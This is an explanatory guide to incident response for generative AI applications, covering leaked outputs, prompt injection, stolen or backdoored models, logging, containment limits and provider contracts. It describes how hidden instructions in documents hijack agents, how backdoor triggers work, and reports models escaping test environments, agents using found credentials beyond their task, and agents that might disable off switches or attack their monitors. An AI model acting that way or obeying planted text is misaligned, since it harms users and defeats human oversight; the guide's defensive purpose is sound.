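# Incident response for generative AI: handling leaked outputs, altered behaviour and compromised models

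## What generative AI changes in incident response

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, limiting, investigating, repairing and reporting a security or safety failure. Organisations have done this for ordinary computer systems for decades, usually by following playbooks, which are written procedures that list the steps for one kind of incident in order and name who is responsible for each. Generative AI models, which produce text, images or actions in response to a prompt, fail in ways that most playbook writers did not have in mind. A model can disclose one customer's data in a reply to another or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, and a thief can copy the file that contains the model.

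The standard American reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Its third revision, SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident is an event that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of the systems that hold it. An actual or threatened violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also counts. The report's examples include ransomware, fraud through phished accounts, and compromised vendor software that goes out to customers.

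Until 2025 the same publication described the work as a cycle of four phases. In an invented example, a payroll clerk types her password into a fake login page. *Preparation* happened earlier, when the company set up logging, backups and a contact list. *Detection and analysis* begins when an alert shows logins to her account from two countries within an hour, and an analyst confirms that she was at her desk. In *containment, eradication and recovery*, the team disables the account, removes a program the intruder installed and restores the files he changed. In *post-incident activity*, the company meets a week later and decides to require a second login factor.

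Nelson and colleagues gave up this circle because the conditions behind it had gone. In 2012, when NIST last drew it, incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two; now they come often, and recovery can take weeks or months. The new model has six functions, which NIST took from its general Cybersecurity Framework:

- Govern: set, communicate and monitor the organisation's strategy and policy on cybersecurity risk.
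- Identify: understand the current risks.
- Protect: use safeguards against them.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: act on a detected incident.
- Recover: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous and serve many purposes besides handling incidents. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself, and teams feed back lessons from these three functions as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a closing meeting.

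The revision also leaves out the details of how to respond. Nelson and colleagues judged it "no longer feasible" to keep these in one static publication, since they change so often and differ so much between technologies. SP 800-61r3 lists outcomes, leaves the steps to others, and lets each organisation keep whichever life cycle suits it, and many kept the old one. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), first matches AI tasks to the six functions and then sets out its workflow in the four older phases.

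### One request through an application

Generative AI makes those steps harder mostly because of how its applications work internally. Suppose a furniture shop runs an assistant on its website, and a customer writes, "Where is my sofa, and can you send it to my new address instead?"

1. An input filter, which may be a simple program or a second model, checks the message for abuse and known attack patterns and passes it on.
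2. The application assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive for this response. At the top stands the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions ("be polite; never offer a discount above 10%"). Below it come the conversation so far and any notes from memory, a store of facts that the application saved after earlier chats.
3. Retrieval adds to this. The application searches a document store for passages that resemble the question, finds the delivery policy and two old emails from the customer, and pastes them into the context.
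4. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, turn the whole context into a response, one fragment of text at a time. At each step they give a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.
5. In this case the first response is a request to use a tool, the shop's order lookup. The application runs the lookup with the shop's own credentials, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A second tool call changes the address. Because the model acts through tools, it is an agent.
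6. An output filter checks the final text for things such as card numbers, the customer reads the answer, and the application may save a new note to memory.

By step 4, everything is one continuous text. The application marks which parts came from the shop and which from the customer, and providers (the companies that develop or host models) train their models to give the shop's instructions more weight. But this is a learned tendency that can fail, and no built-in mechanism prevents a sentence in an old email from working as an instruction.

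The parts also have different owners. The provider normally holds the weights, while the shop, as the deployer, holds the system prompt, the document store and the tools. The shop can rewrite its system prompt in a minute but cannot inspect the weights. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control both the technical records and the means of repair. They asked for contract terms on evidence and notification.

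Not every application has all of these parts. CoSAI lists attack techniques and defences for five designs: a language model alone, one with memory, one with retrieval, an agent, and an agent with retrieval. A responder who knows the design knows where to look, because a model without memory or retrieval cannot have picked up a bad instruction from either.

### Three kinds of incident, and the assumptions that fail

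*Output leakage* is the disclosure of confidential data through what a model writes or sends. In the furniture shop, retrieval might fetch another customer's email and the model might quote the address in it. The data can also come from the system prompt, memory or a tool's result. It can come from the weights too, because models memorise some of their training text. CoSAI calls the extraction of private training data from a model's responses *model inversion*.

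A conventional breach team assumes the leaked data is in a file it can find. It identifies the people affected by working out which database the intruder opened and which rows were copied. When a generative model leaks data in its output, the disclosure may exist only as a sentence the model generated once. That sentence may paraphrase or translate the original, so searching the logs for a street name would miss a description such as "the blue house opposite the school". If the data came from the model's weights, the team also can't remove it by deleting a database row.

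*Prompt-driven behaviour change* happens when text in the context makes the model act against the deployer's intentions. Sometimes the deployer's own staff cause it with a careless or unauthorised edit to the system prompt. When an attacker causes it with text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, it is called prompt injection. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct prompt injection) or plant it in a document, web page or message that the application will later place in the context (indirect prompt injection), for example as white text on a white background in a supplier's PDF. Jailbreaking, a related term, means getting a model past its safety training, and is usually done by a user who wants the forbidden answer for themselves.

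Responders can no longer assume that an intrusion involves malware or a stolen login. If planted text makes the assistant email an order history to a stranger, the assistant uses its own valid credentials and its normal email tool, so a virus scan finds nothing and the login records look ordinary. ExecutiveGov reports the same concern from the NIST workshop, that the usual monitoring of networks, machines and identities may not capture prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised actions. The evidence is a paragraph in the assistant's context, which is lost unless the application stored it.

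Nor does a patch reliably close the hole. The comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, is instructive. Programmers can stop that attack because a database accepts the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the data never runs as a command. Language models have no such separation. A filter that blocks one wording of an injection leaves the attacker free to reword it or translate it, and better training of the model lowers the attacker's success rate without bringing it to zero. The repair that does hold is to take away the access or the tool that made the injection worth trying. (A bad edit to the system prompt is an easier case. Putting back the earlier version usually does cure it.)

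*Model compromise* is the theft, copying or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights or the files shipped with them. CoSAI counts both copying the weights and rebuilding a model from its answers as theft. Tampering can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. CoSAI gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe.

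Thieves may steal a model's weights through a conventional break-in. The conventional response then closes the breach but does not recover the weights. A company can cancel a stolen password, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely. A backdoor in the weights is hard to find. Scanners catch ordinary malicious code hidden in the files that accompany a model, but the backdoor is a small difference among billions of numbers and contains no code. The model also passes its usual tests unless they include the trigger.

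The assumption that the same input gives the same output also fails for all three. Investigators of ordinary software reproduce a fault by repeating the steps that led to it. But a model's response is partly random. If a fault appears in one response out of fifty, a single re-run will miss it 98% of the time, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the fault is absent.

Real incidents often fall into two categories at once. CoSAI's example of prompt injection is a prompt that makes an assistant disclose restricted information, which is also output leakage. Responders then have to find both the people whose data leaked and the text that caused the leak.

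The table sorts the steps of a conventional plan by how well they survive.

| Step | Status | With a generative AI application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint an incident lead with authority to decide | Carries over | CoSAI makes the lead answerable for taking a model offline as well |
| Revoke stolen credentials and replace keys | Carries over | Includes the keys and tokens that agents use |
| Review the incident and update the plan | Carries over | No change in method |
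| Keep an inventory of assets | Needs changing | CoSAI adds datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies |
| Monitor networks, machines and logins | Needs changing | Add what went into the context, what came out and which tools the model called |
| Isolate the affected machine | Needs changing | An agent may reach many services, so responders must cut its permissions too (ExecutiveGov) |
| Reproduce the fault | Needs changing | Replay the recorded input many times and count |
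| Patch the vulnerability | Needs changing | Restrict data and tools; treat filters as partial |
| Restore from backup | Needs changing | Return to a known-good version of weights, prompts and settings, then test it |
| Find what the model disclosed in paraphrase | Missing | Search by meaning as well as by exact text |
| Remove planted text from memory and the document store | Missing | Otherwise the next retrieval can bring the attack back |
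| Check a model for hidden triggers | Missing | No scan gives a sure answer; a trusted earlier copy is the fallback |

### The guidance so far

Several bodies have tried to fill the gaps. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, issued an incident response guide for generative AI in July 2025. CoSAI's framework is dated 27 October 2025. It leaves general incident response to NIST and others and covers only what AI adds, including details such as who may put new weights into service. It has six sample playbooks, none of them about stolen weights. Five deal with prompt injection or with poisoned training data, memory or documents, and the sixth deals with an attack that tricks a cloud server into revealing its credentials.

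A year later, on 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They were responding to disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. *Key Practices* uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean simply AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the wording to a recent executive order that told agencies to use it in official communications.

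The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the undesired activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly.

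Much of this is familiar security practice with cross-references to SP 800-61r3. The rest is new because the agent itself may work against the responders. The three agencies tell developers to build controls that assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to the summary in the National Law Review, they also want investigators to check key facts with humans and with models from outside the family of the model under investigation, and to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If the incident happened during training, developers should recover without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. No conventional playbook has an equivalent of that last step, because restoring an ordinary server involves no training.

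The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but added that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. A company with a support chatbot will find the stages useful but much of the detail irrelevant.

Guidance for that company is still to come. In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop of more than 400 participants and sets out a programme of work without deadlines. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Related documents would cover data, models, agents and the supply chain, and NIST may also revise its logging guidance.

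### What counts as a control incident

The October document introduces the term "SI control incident", which will probably spread into contracts and insurance forms, as the National Law Review expects. It means an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. The controls may be explicit or implicit, and an incident counts even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an SI control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

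The key term is "uninstructed", which the three agencies explain as meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A second footnote distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident, while one that makes a payment nobody authorised causes only a control incident.

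In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to summarise supplier invoices, and one morning a monitor reports that the agent has opened the payroll system. If an invoice contained hidden instructions to do so, this is prompt injection and an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If there were no such instructions, and the agent used a password it found in a spreadsheet because payroll data would help with the task, this is a control incident. If an engineer had found the exposed password before the agent used it, the company could have logged a near-miss. The alert is identical in the first two versions, so responders can tell them apart only by checking the stored context.

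In a TechRadar opinion column, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objects to this scope. The definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoors. The agencies tell developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but omit identity: the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. And the document addresses the laboratories, although about half of the incidents the columnist counted reached an outside party, and none of the organisations hit was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

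The first objection is right in substance, though the footnote excludes a little less than the column suggests. It excludes incidents caused primarily by injected actions, but an agent that went well beyond an injected instruction could still produce a control incident. The distinction matters because developers have to look for a fault in the model and its training when nobody instructed the agent, whereas an injected instruction means there is an attacker to find. The objection about identity holds for the list of monitoring layers but not for the whole document, which calls for limiting agents to the access their task requires and revoking credentials afterwards. The agencies do tell laboratories to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts, but they don't provide a procedure for the company that receives the notice. That company can still use SP 800-61r3, which treats an agent's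 intrusion like any other. The columnist, whose firm sells security services and who therefore has an interest in the question, gives it the same advice.

### Extend the old plan or write a new one

These documents reflect a disagreement about whether AI needs its own incident procedures. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for building AI response into "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides for the NIST workshop). NIST took the same approach when it decided to revise SP 800-61 rather than start afresh. A good practical argument for this approach is that responders already know how to handle much of what people call an AI incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) separates cases in which AI is the victim or target from those in which it is used to deceive, for instance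 by writing a more convincing phishing email. A team that receives such an email can handle it with its existing phishing playbook.

Others think incident response needs more than an extension of existing practice. In workshop abstracts published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, called the four older phases "proven" but argued that "each phase requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an agent. NIST's Internal Report 8621 goes further and says, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

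Some of this difference comes from describing incident response at different levels of detail. The six functions still apply, because an organisation has to detect, respond to and recover from incidents whatever the system is. The assumptions that fail are all in the detailed steps, which SP 800-61r3 no longer contains. Someone has to write those steps, and it matters little whether they appear in an annex to an old plan or in a separate document.

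The harder disagreement is about failures without an attacker. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose because of a model error. Nobody threatened the confidentiality or availability of anything, and the federal definition of an incident fits badly, if at all. The right people to call may be a pharmacist and a lawyer rather than the security team. This is the best argument for separate procedures, which would belong in NIST's possible Part B.

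A wholly separate plan would cause problems in the first hour of any incident. The responders in the invoice case cannot yet know whether they face an attacker, a misbehaving agent or a bad configuration, and two plans with two chains of command would force them to guess. They would not have to guess if there were one intake and one incident lead, with specialised playbooks that branch off once there is evidence. Either arrangement may still be too slow. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, and in that case the first limits on the system have to work before anyone opens a playbook.

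## Preparing: records, authority and ways to limit the system

Before an incident, an organisation needs limits that can take effect before anyone opens a playbook, and records that help responders choose between them. It should start with the records, because the later steps depend on them. Responders can't switch off a tool they don't know the assistant has, or compare the current system prompt with an earlier version that nobody saved.

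### The inventory and the known-good versions

The first job is to list every part of the application that could fail, leak or come under attack. The table does this for the furniture shop's assistant, with invented entries.

| Part | What to record | The shop's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Provider, exact version, sampling settings | Hosted model, August version, low randomness |
| Prompts | Full text, version number, who may edit | Version 41, two named editors |
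| Data stores | Contents, whose data, who can add to them | Delivery policy; customer emails, which any outsider can add to by writing in |
| Tools | What each can read or change | Order lookup (read); address change (write) |
| Credentials | Which account or key each part uses, and how to revoke it | One account for both order tools |
| Suppliers | Contract, night contact, records they hold | Model provider, cloud host |

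In writing the list, the shop finds that both order tools log in through the same account, so it cannot revoke the address-change tool's access without also losing order lookup. It should give each tool its own account now, before an incident.

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) reports that AI systems create credentials (accounts, keys and access tokens) that "never appear in IR asset inventories". When an attacker takes one over, responders don't know what it can reach or how to revoke it. Saul wants each credential to have a human owner, a record of its normal behaviour, a tested way to revoke it, and a note of which part of the business stops if it is revoked. He draws on his team's work with Amazon's cloud customers but gives no counts, so it is hard to say how common the gap is. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop raised the same need.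 Saul suggests starting with a single AI system and finishing its record, which seems better than a half-complete list of forty systems.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends a software bill of materials for parts that come from outside. This is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their origins. The AI version, proposed by the G7 countries' cybersecurity group, covers models, training, datasets, licences and infrastructure, among other things. If responders hear that a dataset was poisoned, the list helps them find which products used it. The institute acknowledges that the list does not directly show how a system behaves while it runs.

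Besides the inventory of what is running now, responders need a known-good version they can restore. This is a stored copy of the weights, prompts and settings that the organisation has tested and whose integrity it can check. The usual check is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The organisation computes the hash when a version passes its tests and again before restoring that version. It should store the hashes separately from the files, since an intruder who can replace a file can also replace a hash stored beside it. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the organisation tested, so it will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier delivered it.

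A deployer that rents a hosted model can't hash its weights, but it can record the version name, ask the model a fixed set of test questions every week and keep the answers. Some variation is normal, but a marked shift may be the deployer's only sign that something behind the version name has changed. The deployer also needs to keep dated copies of the document store and the memory. CoSAI tells teams to back up embeddings, the numerical index that retrieval searches, and to practise restoring from their backups.

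### What to log

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that the evidence of an AI incident is often in the text rather than in the network records. CoSAI lists twelve fields to record for each request, and eight of them are the most useful in an investigation.

| Field | What investigators use it to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Timestamp | In what order things happened across several systems |
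| Identity | Which user or which machine account made the request |
| Prompt text | Whether someone typed an attack, and its exact wording |
| Output text | What the model disclosed, and therefore to whom the organisation owes notice |
| Model name and version | Whether the trouble began with an update or an unauthorised swap |
| Retrieved documents | Which file carried the planted instruction or the leaked data |
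| Tool calls | What the agent did, with which arguments |
| Session or trace identifier | Which of these records belong to the same conversation |

The other four (the amount of text, response time, the model's confidence, and drift in its inputs and outputs) are more useful for detecting problems than for explaining them.

Output text is the log field that a team can't reconstruct later. If the team keeps the prompt but loses the output, it can run the prompt again, but it will probably get a different reply and won't know whether the original contained a customer's address.

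CoSAI's list has no separate field for the system prompt, although its passage on forensics calls the system prompt and other parameters essential. A team that logs only the items on the list might be unable to prove which instructions were in force during an incident. It should add the prompt's version number to every record, along with the sampling settings, the filters' decisions, and any notes the application read from or wrote to memory. For retrieved documents, the log should identify the exact version and passage, not just the title, because somebody may edit or delete the document afterwards.

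In NIST's workshop abstracts, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike calls AI infrastructure "often unlogged". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security vendor, writes that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured beforehand, which presumably means everything a team needs to run the same request again. Both firms sell help with such problems, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because a team can't log conversations after they have happened.

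Someone must also be able to query the logs quickly. Saul proposes a reference card that lists, for each business function, the question to ask, the log that holds the answer and the query to run. On the furniture shop's card, the line for customer support might give the question "whose emails did the assistant quote?", the retrieval log, and a saved search that lists every email the assistant fetched in a given hour.

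### How long to keep it

A full log is a second copy of everything customers type, including addresses, complaints and sometimes details of their health. It would be as useful to a thief as it is to investigators. European data-protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as the purpose of the data requires. CoSAI asks for privacy controls on prompt logs and tells organisations to set retention goals when they design the system, but it does not suggest a retention period.

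Storage cost is rarely the deciding factor. In an invented example, the furniture shop's assistant holds 5,000 conversations a day with four model calls each, for a total of 20,000 calls. The context averages 30 kilobytes per call, and the output and tool results add another 6 kilobytes.

- Per day: 20,000 × 36 kilobytes = 0.72 gigabytes
- For 30 days: about 22 gigabytes, holding 150,000 conversations
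- For 180 days: about 130 gigabytes, holding 900,000 conversations

At 3 cents per gigabyte per month, 180 days of logs cost about $4 a month to store. A searchable log system at fifty times that price would still cost under $200 a month. Much of the context also repeats from call to call, so the shop could save each system prompt and document once and log a reference to it. The greater concern is that keeping logs longer increases the number of conversations a thief could take.

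The retention period should depend on how long incidents go unnoticed. Saul advises checking that retention covers the mean time to detection, starting with the systems that matter most to the business. I think retention should be longer than the mean.

If the shop's last ten incidents took 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 25, 74 and 125 days to detect (again invented), the mean is 26 days, and a 30-day log would have lost the beginning of the two slowest cases. With a 90-day log, the shop would have had 16 days to save the earliest records in the 74-day case, but would already have lost the first 35 days of records in the 125-day case.

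There are three ways to ease the conflict with privacy, and each has a drawback. Keeping full text for a short time, say 30 days, holds the least data but fails in these slow cases. Redaction removes names, addresses and card numbers before storage, but someone investigating a leak needs to know whose address it was. Replacing each address with a code computed from it with a secret key partly solves this problem. The same address always gives the same code, so the team can compute the code for the address of a customer who complains and search for it, though this finds only exact matches. Separate access keeps everything but stops the people who use the logs every day from reading the full text. This reduces snooping and casual theft but not the amount of data held.

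The shop could combine them by having engineers work from a redacted log and putting the full text in an encrypted archive that the security lead and the privacy officer can open only together. After 180 days it would delete the full text and keep only times, version numbers, document identifiers and tool names for another year. The system also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as someone declares an incident.

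### Limits short of a shutdown

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Microsoft adds that investigators may never isolate a single defect, since training data, retrieval and the user's input can together produce the behaviour. Most firms can do without an assistant for a night but would find three weeks much harder, so they need limits they can work under for that long.

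The table lists measures from mild to severe, most of them from CoSAI and Saul. The allocation in the last column is invented for the furniture shop.

| Limit | What it can stop | What it costs | Who may order it at 3 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down or block a user | Bulk extraction, repeated probing | Some honest customers wait | Automatic rule or on-call engineer |
| Add an emergency filter | A known phrase or type of data | Blocks harmless messages; misses rewordings | On-call engineer |
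| Switch off one tool | Harmful actions through that tool | Staff do the task by hand; jobs may stop halfway | On-call engineer |
| Cut off one retrieval source | Planted or confidential documents | Vaguer answers | On-call engineer |
| Suspend memory | Planted notes, leaks between sessions | Customers repeat themselves | On-call engineer |
| Switch to a fallback model | A fault in the current model | Weaker answers; prompts and tools may not suit it | Incident lead |
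| Shut everything down | All further output and actions | The whole service | Incident lead, or the engineer after ten minutes without an answer |

Responders should go straight to the limit that stops the harm rather than try these limits in order. If the assistant is emailing order histories to a stranger, they should switch off email first, because a rate limit would only slow the leak. CoSAI also lists lowering the model's randomness as a containment measure for simple systems. This seems weak, because if the bad answer is the most likely one, the model will give it more often when randomness is lower.

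Operators can limit part of a system only if engineers have built a way to do so. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a retrieval dataset that accidentally contains personal information. An operator that cannot isolate the affected files or tables may have to stop the whole system. The institute also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working while the AI system is misbehaving. This is important for agents because an agent, or whoever has hijacked it, might be able to disable an off switch that runs on the agent's own account.

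Every limit can itself cause damage. Saul has seen customers improvise during an incident and do more harm than the attacker. For example, they kill an agent and corrupt the data it was working on, or isolate a document index and bring down the production service that relies on it. If the furniture shop stops its agent at the wrong moment, the agent might have cancelled the old delivery without booking a new one. The shop therefore needs a list of half-finished jobs as well as an off switch. Saul recommends that engineers and business owners together write a decision tree for each component, showing the business impact of every option, including doing nothing.

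### Who decides at 3 a.m.

CoSAI's responsibility matrix separates the person accountable for a decision from the people who carry it out, those who must be consulted and those who are only informed. The incident lead is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. The roles are the same for declaring an incident, except that the legal team is only informed. The legal team is accountable for external statements, and the communications team does the work.

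The matrix needs two additions before it will work at night. It has no row for anything milder than taking the model offline, which is why the shop's table assigns each limit separately. Listing the legal team as "consulted" could also delay a shutdown until a lawyer is available. To avoid this, the legal team can agree the conditions for a shutdown in advance and be told about it the next morning.

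The shop can let a junior engineer act alone overnight because stopping a leak then costs little. Suppose the assistant begins quoting other customers' addresses at 3 a.m., in one conversation out of 50, and handles 60 conversations an hour. Waiting until the office opens at 8 would allow about six more disclosures over 300 conversations. If each conversation the assistant can't handle costs $5 in staff time, a complete shutdown until 8 costs $1,500. Cutting off only the email archive, which 40% of conversations need, costs $600 and stops the leak if the archive is the source. No manager should have to get up to approve either sum. A shutdown on the busiest day of a sale might cost a hundred times as much, so Saul's advice to set approval levels by business impact as well as technical severity makes sense.

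Without a written rule, an engineer who shuts down the service risks blame, because everyone can see the outage but not the harm she prevented. She will be tempted to wait for more evidence. It also has to be clear which team she answers to. The Cloud Security Alliance wants organisations to settle ownership beforehand among the security operations centre, the application team and the AI platform team, or to set up a formal arrangement between them. Brennen lists another choice for the written policy, whether to watch a suspected attacker for a while or interrupt him at once. Restarting the service should require separate permission, from someone more senior than the person who can stop it.

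People are too slow to contain some failures. At 60 conversations an hour, the ten-minute wait for the incident lead does the shop very little harm, but an agent sending 100 emails a minute would send 1,000 in that time. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend setting out responses to defined scenarios in a policy and building infrastructure to enforce them automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, so that an agent does not keep running unwatched after its monitor crashes. Automatic limits will sometimes trip on harmless activity, and an attacker who learns the trigger can use it to knock the service offline, which is a reason to start by automating limits that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse.

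The three agencies also ask for a channel for outsiders to report incidents. For the shop, this can be as simple as an address on its website, provided somebody checks the messages at night.

### What the provider holds

A deployer that uses a hosted model can log what it sends and what comes back. It cannot see the provider's internal filters and access records, tell whether other customers have the same problem, or restore an old version that the provider has withdrawn. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and server security, and makes deployers responsible for prompts, context, filtering in the application and detecting incidents. The division is reasonable, but a deployer may be unable to tell who is responsible for a fault without the provider's records.

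The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which a company's planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is normal, and the service provider says it received an unexpected command. The user company never learns the cause and scales back its use of AI. In a version with a better outcome, another AI analyses the agent's logs and automatically blocks the shipment, which assumes that the second AI can recognise the hidden command.

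Contracts can close part of the gap. Besides terms on evidence and notification, participants at the NIST workshop wanted audit rights and clear lines of communication, according to ExecutiveGov. For the furniture shop, four terms would matter most (the deadlines are invented):

- Notice: the provider tells a named contact within 24 hours when it learns of an incident affecting the shop's data or model version.
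- Log access: within 12 hours of a request, it hands over its records of the shop's calls, including filter decisions and configuration changes.
- Version pinning: the shop stays on a named version until it chooses to move, and gets 90 days' warning before the provider withdraws it.
- Evidence preservation: on request, the provider stops deleting the relevant records for 90 days.

A pinned version may miss safety improvements. Preserving evidence can conflict with a privacy setting the shop chose. If the provider agreed not to store any prompts, it has none to preserve, and the shop's own log is the only copy. If the shop buys through a reseller, the reseller's contract with the provider must include the same duties, or the reseller will be promising records it can't obtain.

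A small customer will mostly have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it can compare terms before it buys and keep its own logs of every prompt, output and tool call. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the customer may be unable to keep these logs because the vendor holds the agent's records. Log access is then the most important term in the contract.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one and make the decisions aloud. CoSAI recommends one every quarter, with changing scenarios and people from several departments. Saul wants machine-learning engineers and business owners to take part, since many engineers who understand the model have never helped respond to an incident.

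CISA ran two early exercises in 2024 with companies and other governments. More than 50 experts attended the first, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. It dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, or connected systems and data, seriously enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims were to examine how companies respond to a multistage incident and find where they and the government could share information. The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

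CISA published the scenarios and aims but no scores or list of failures, so the main visible result is the finished playbook, a 33-page document on voluntary information-sharing. According to ExecutiveGov, its checklist includes a description of the incident, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. An organisation with a poor inventory and sparse logs would struggle to complete it.

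In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses a 60-minute role-play. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. No attacker is involved, and the players have to decide whether anyone should keep trusting the tool. Brennen reports no measurements of whether players do better afterwards. She chose accidents because 95% of the incidents in an analysis of 169 that the media reported between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The share of attacks may well be higher today, because the figure predates the spread of generative AI and successful attackers often stay out of the news. Even so, a team that rehearses only attacks leaves out a large class of failures.

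CoSAI pairs tabletop exercises with technical drills because talking through a shutdown doesn't prove that the switch works. In the drills, staff search real logs, apply the limits and time themselves. In an invented example, the furniture shop's on-call engineer takes 4 minutes to cut off the email archive, but 50 minutes to find out which emails the assistant had quoted, because the retrieval log recorded titles without version numbers. When she then revokes the address-change tool's access, order lookup also stops working because both use the same account.

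## Detecting, classifying and investigating an incident

The engineer in that drill knew something was wrong because her colleagues had told her. In a real incident, somebody has to notice the problem first, and with generative AI that may well be a customer.

### Where the first sign comes from

User reports are among the best signs of output leakage. A shop's customer who sees a stranger's address in the assistant's reply knows at once that something has leaked, even though all the shop's machines are working normally. But the report is lost if a support clerk apologises for the mistake and closes the ticket. The shop should therefore give support staff a short list of complaints to send straight to the on-call engineer, such as another person's data in a reply or an action that nobody asked for. Users are much worse at noticing prompt injection, because the answer they see often looks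 ordinary.

Output filters can raise an alert as well as block a reply. CoSAI also suggests checks for similarity of meaning and classifiers built on language models, which can catch some rewordings that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. Because these classifiers are also models that process hostile text, CoSAI calls for strong security controls around them too.

Canary data is false information that an organisation plants so that its appearance elsewhere signals a leak. The shop could add to its email archive a letter from a customer who doesn't exist. Nobody has a legitimate reason to ask about her, so if her address turns up in an output, something has almost certainly leaked. An invented sentence in the system prompt can reveal leaks of the prompt in the same way. Canaries cause very few false alarms, but they reveal only the leaks that include them. If one record in 1,000 is a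 canary, the shop will nearly always miss the leak of a single address, but a thief who copies 3,000 records at random has a 95% chance of taking at least one canary.

For an agent, the tool log is often more useful than the conversation. If a shop's order lookup normally runs once or twice per conversation, for the logged-in customer, forty lookups in one conversation are suspicious whatever the model wrote. Outsiders also find things the organisation can't see, such as when a researcher finds its customers' data on a public website.

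Network monitoring misses many of these incidents. A reply containing a leaked address reaches the customer's browser over the same encrypted connection as a correct answer and is about the same size. A planted instruction can arrive in an email that looks like normal traffic to the inbox. Network monitoring is still useful for detecting an agent that scans internal machines or a thief who copies a large model's weights, which can involve transferring hundreds of gigabytes.

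### Most alerts are false

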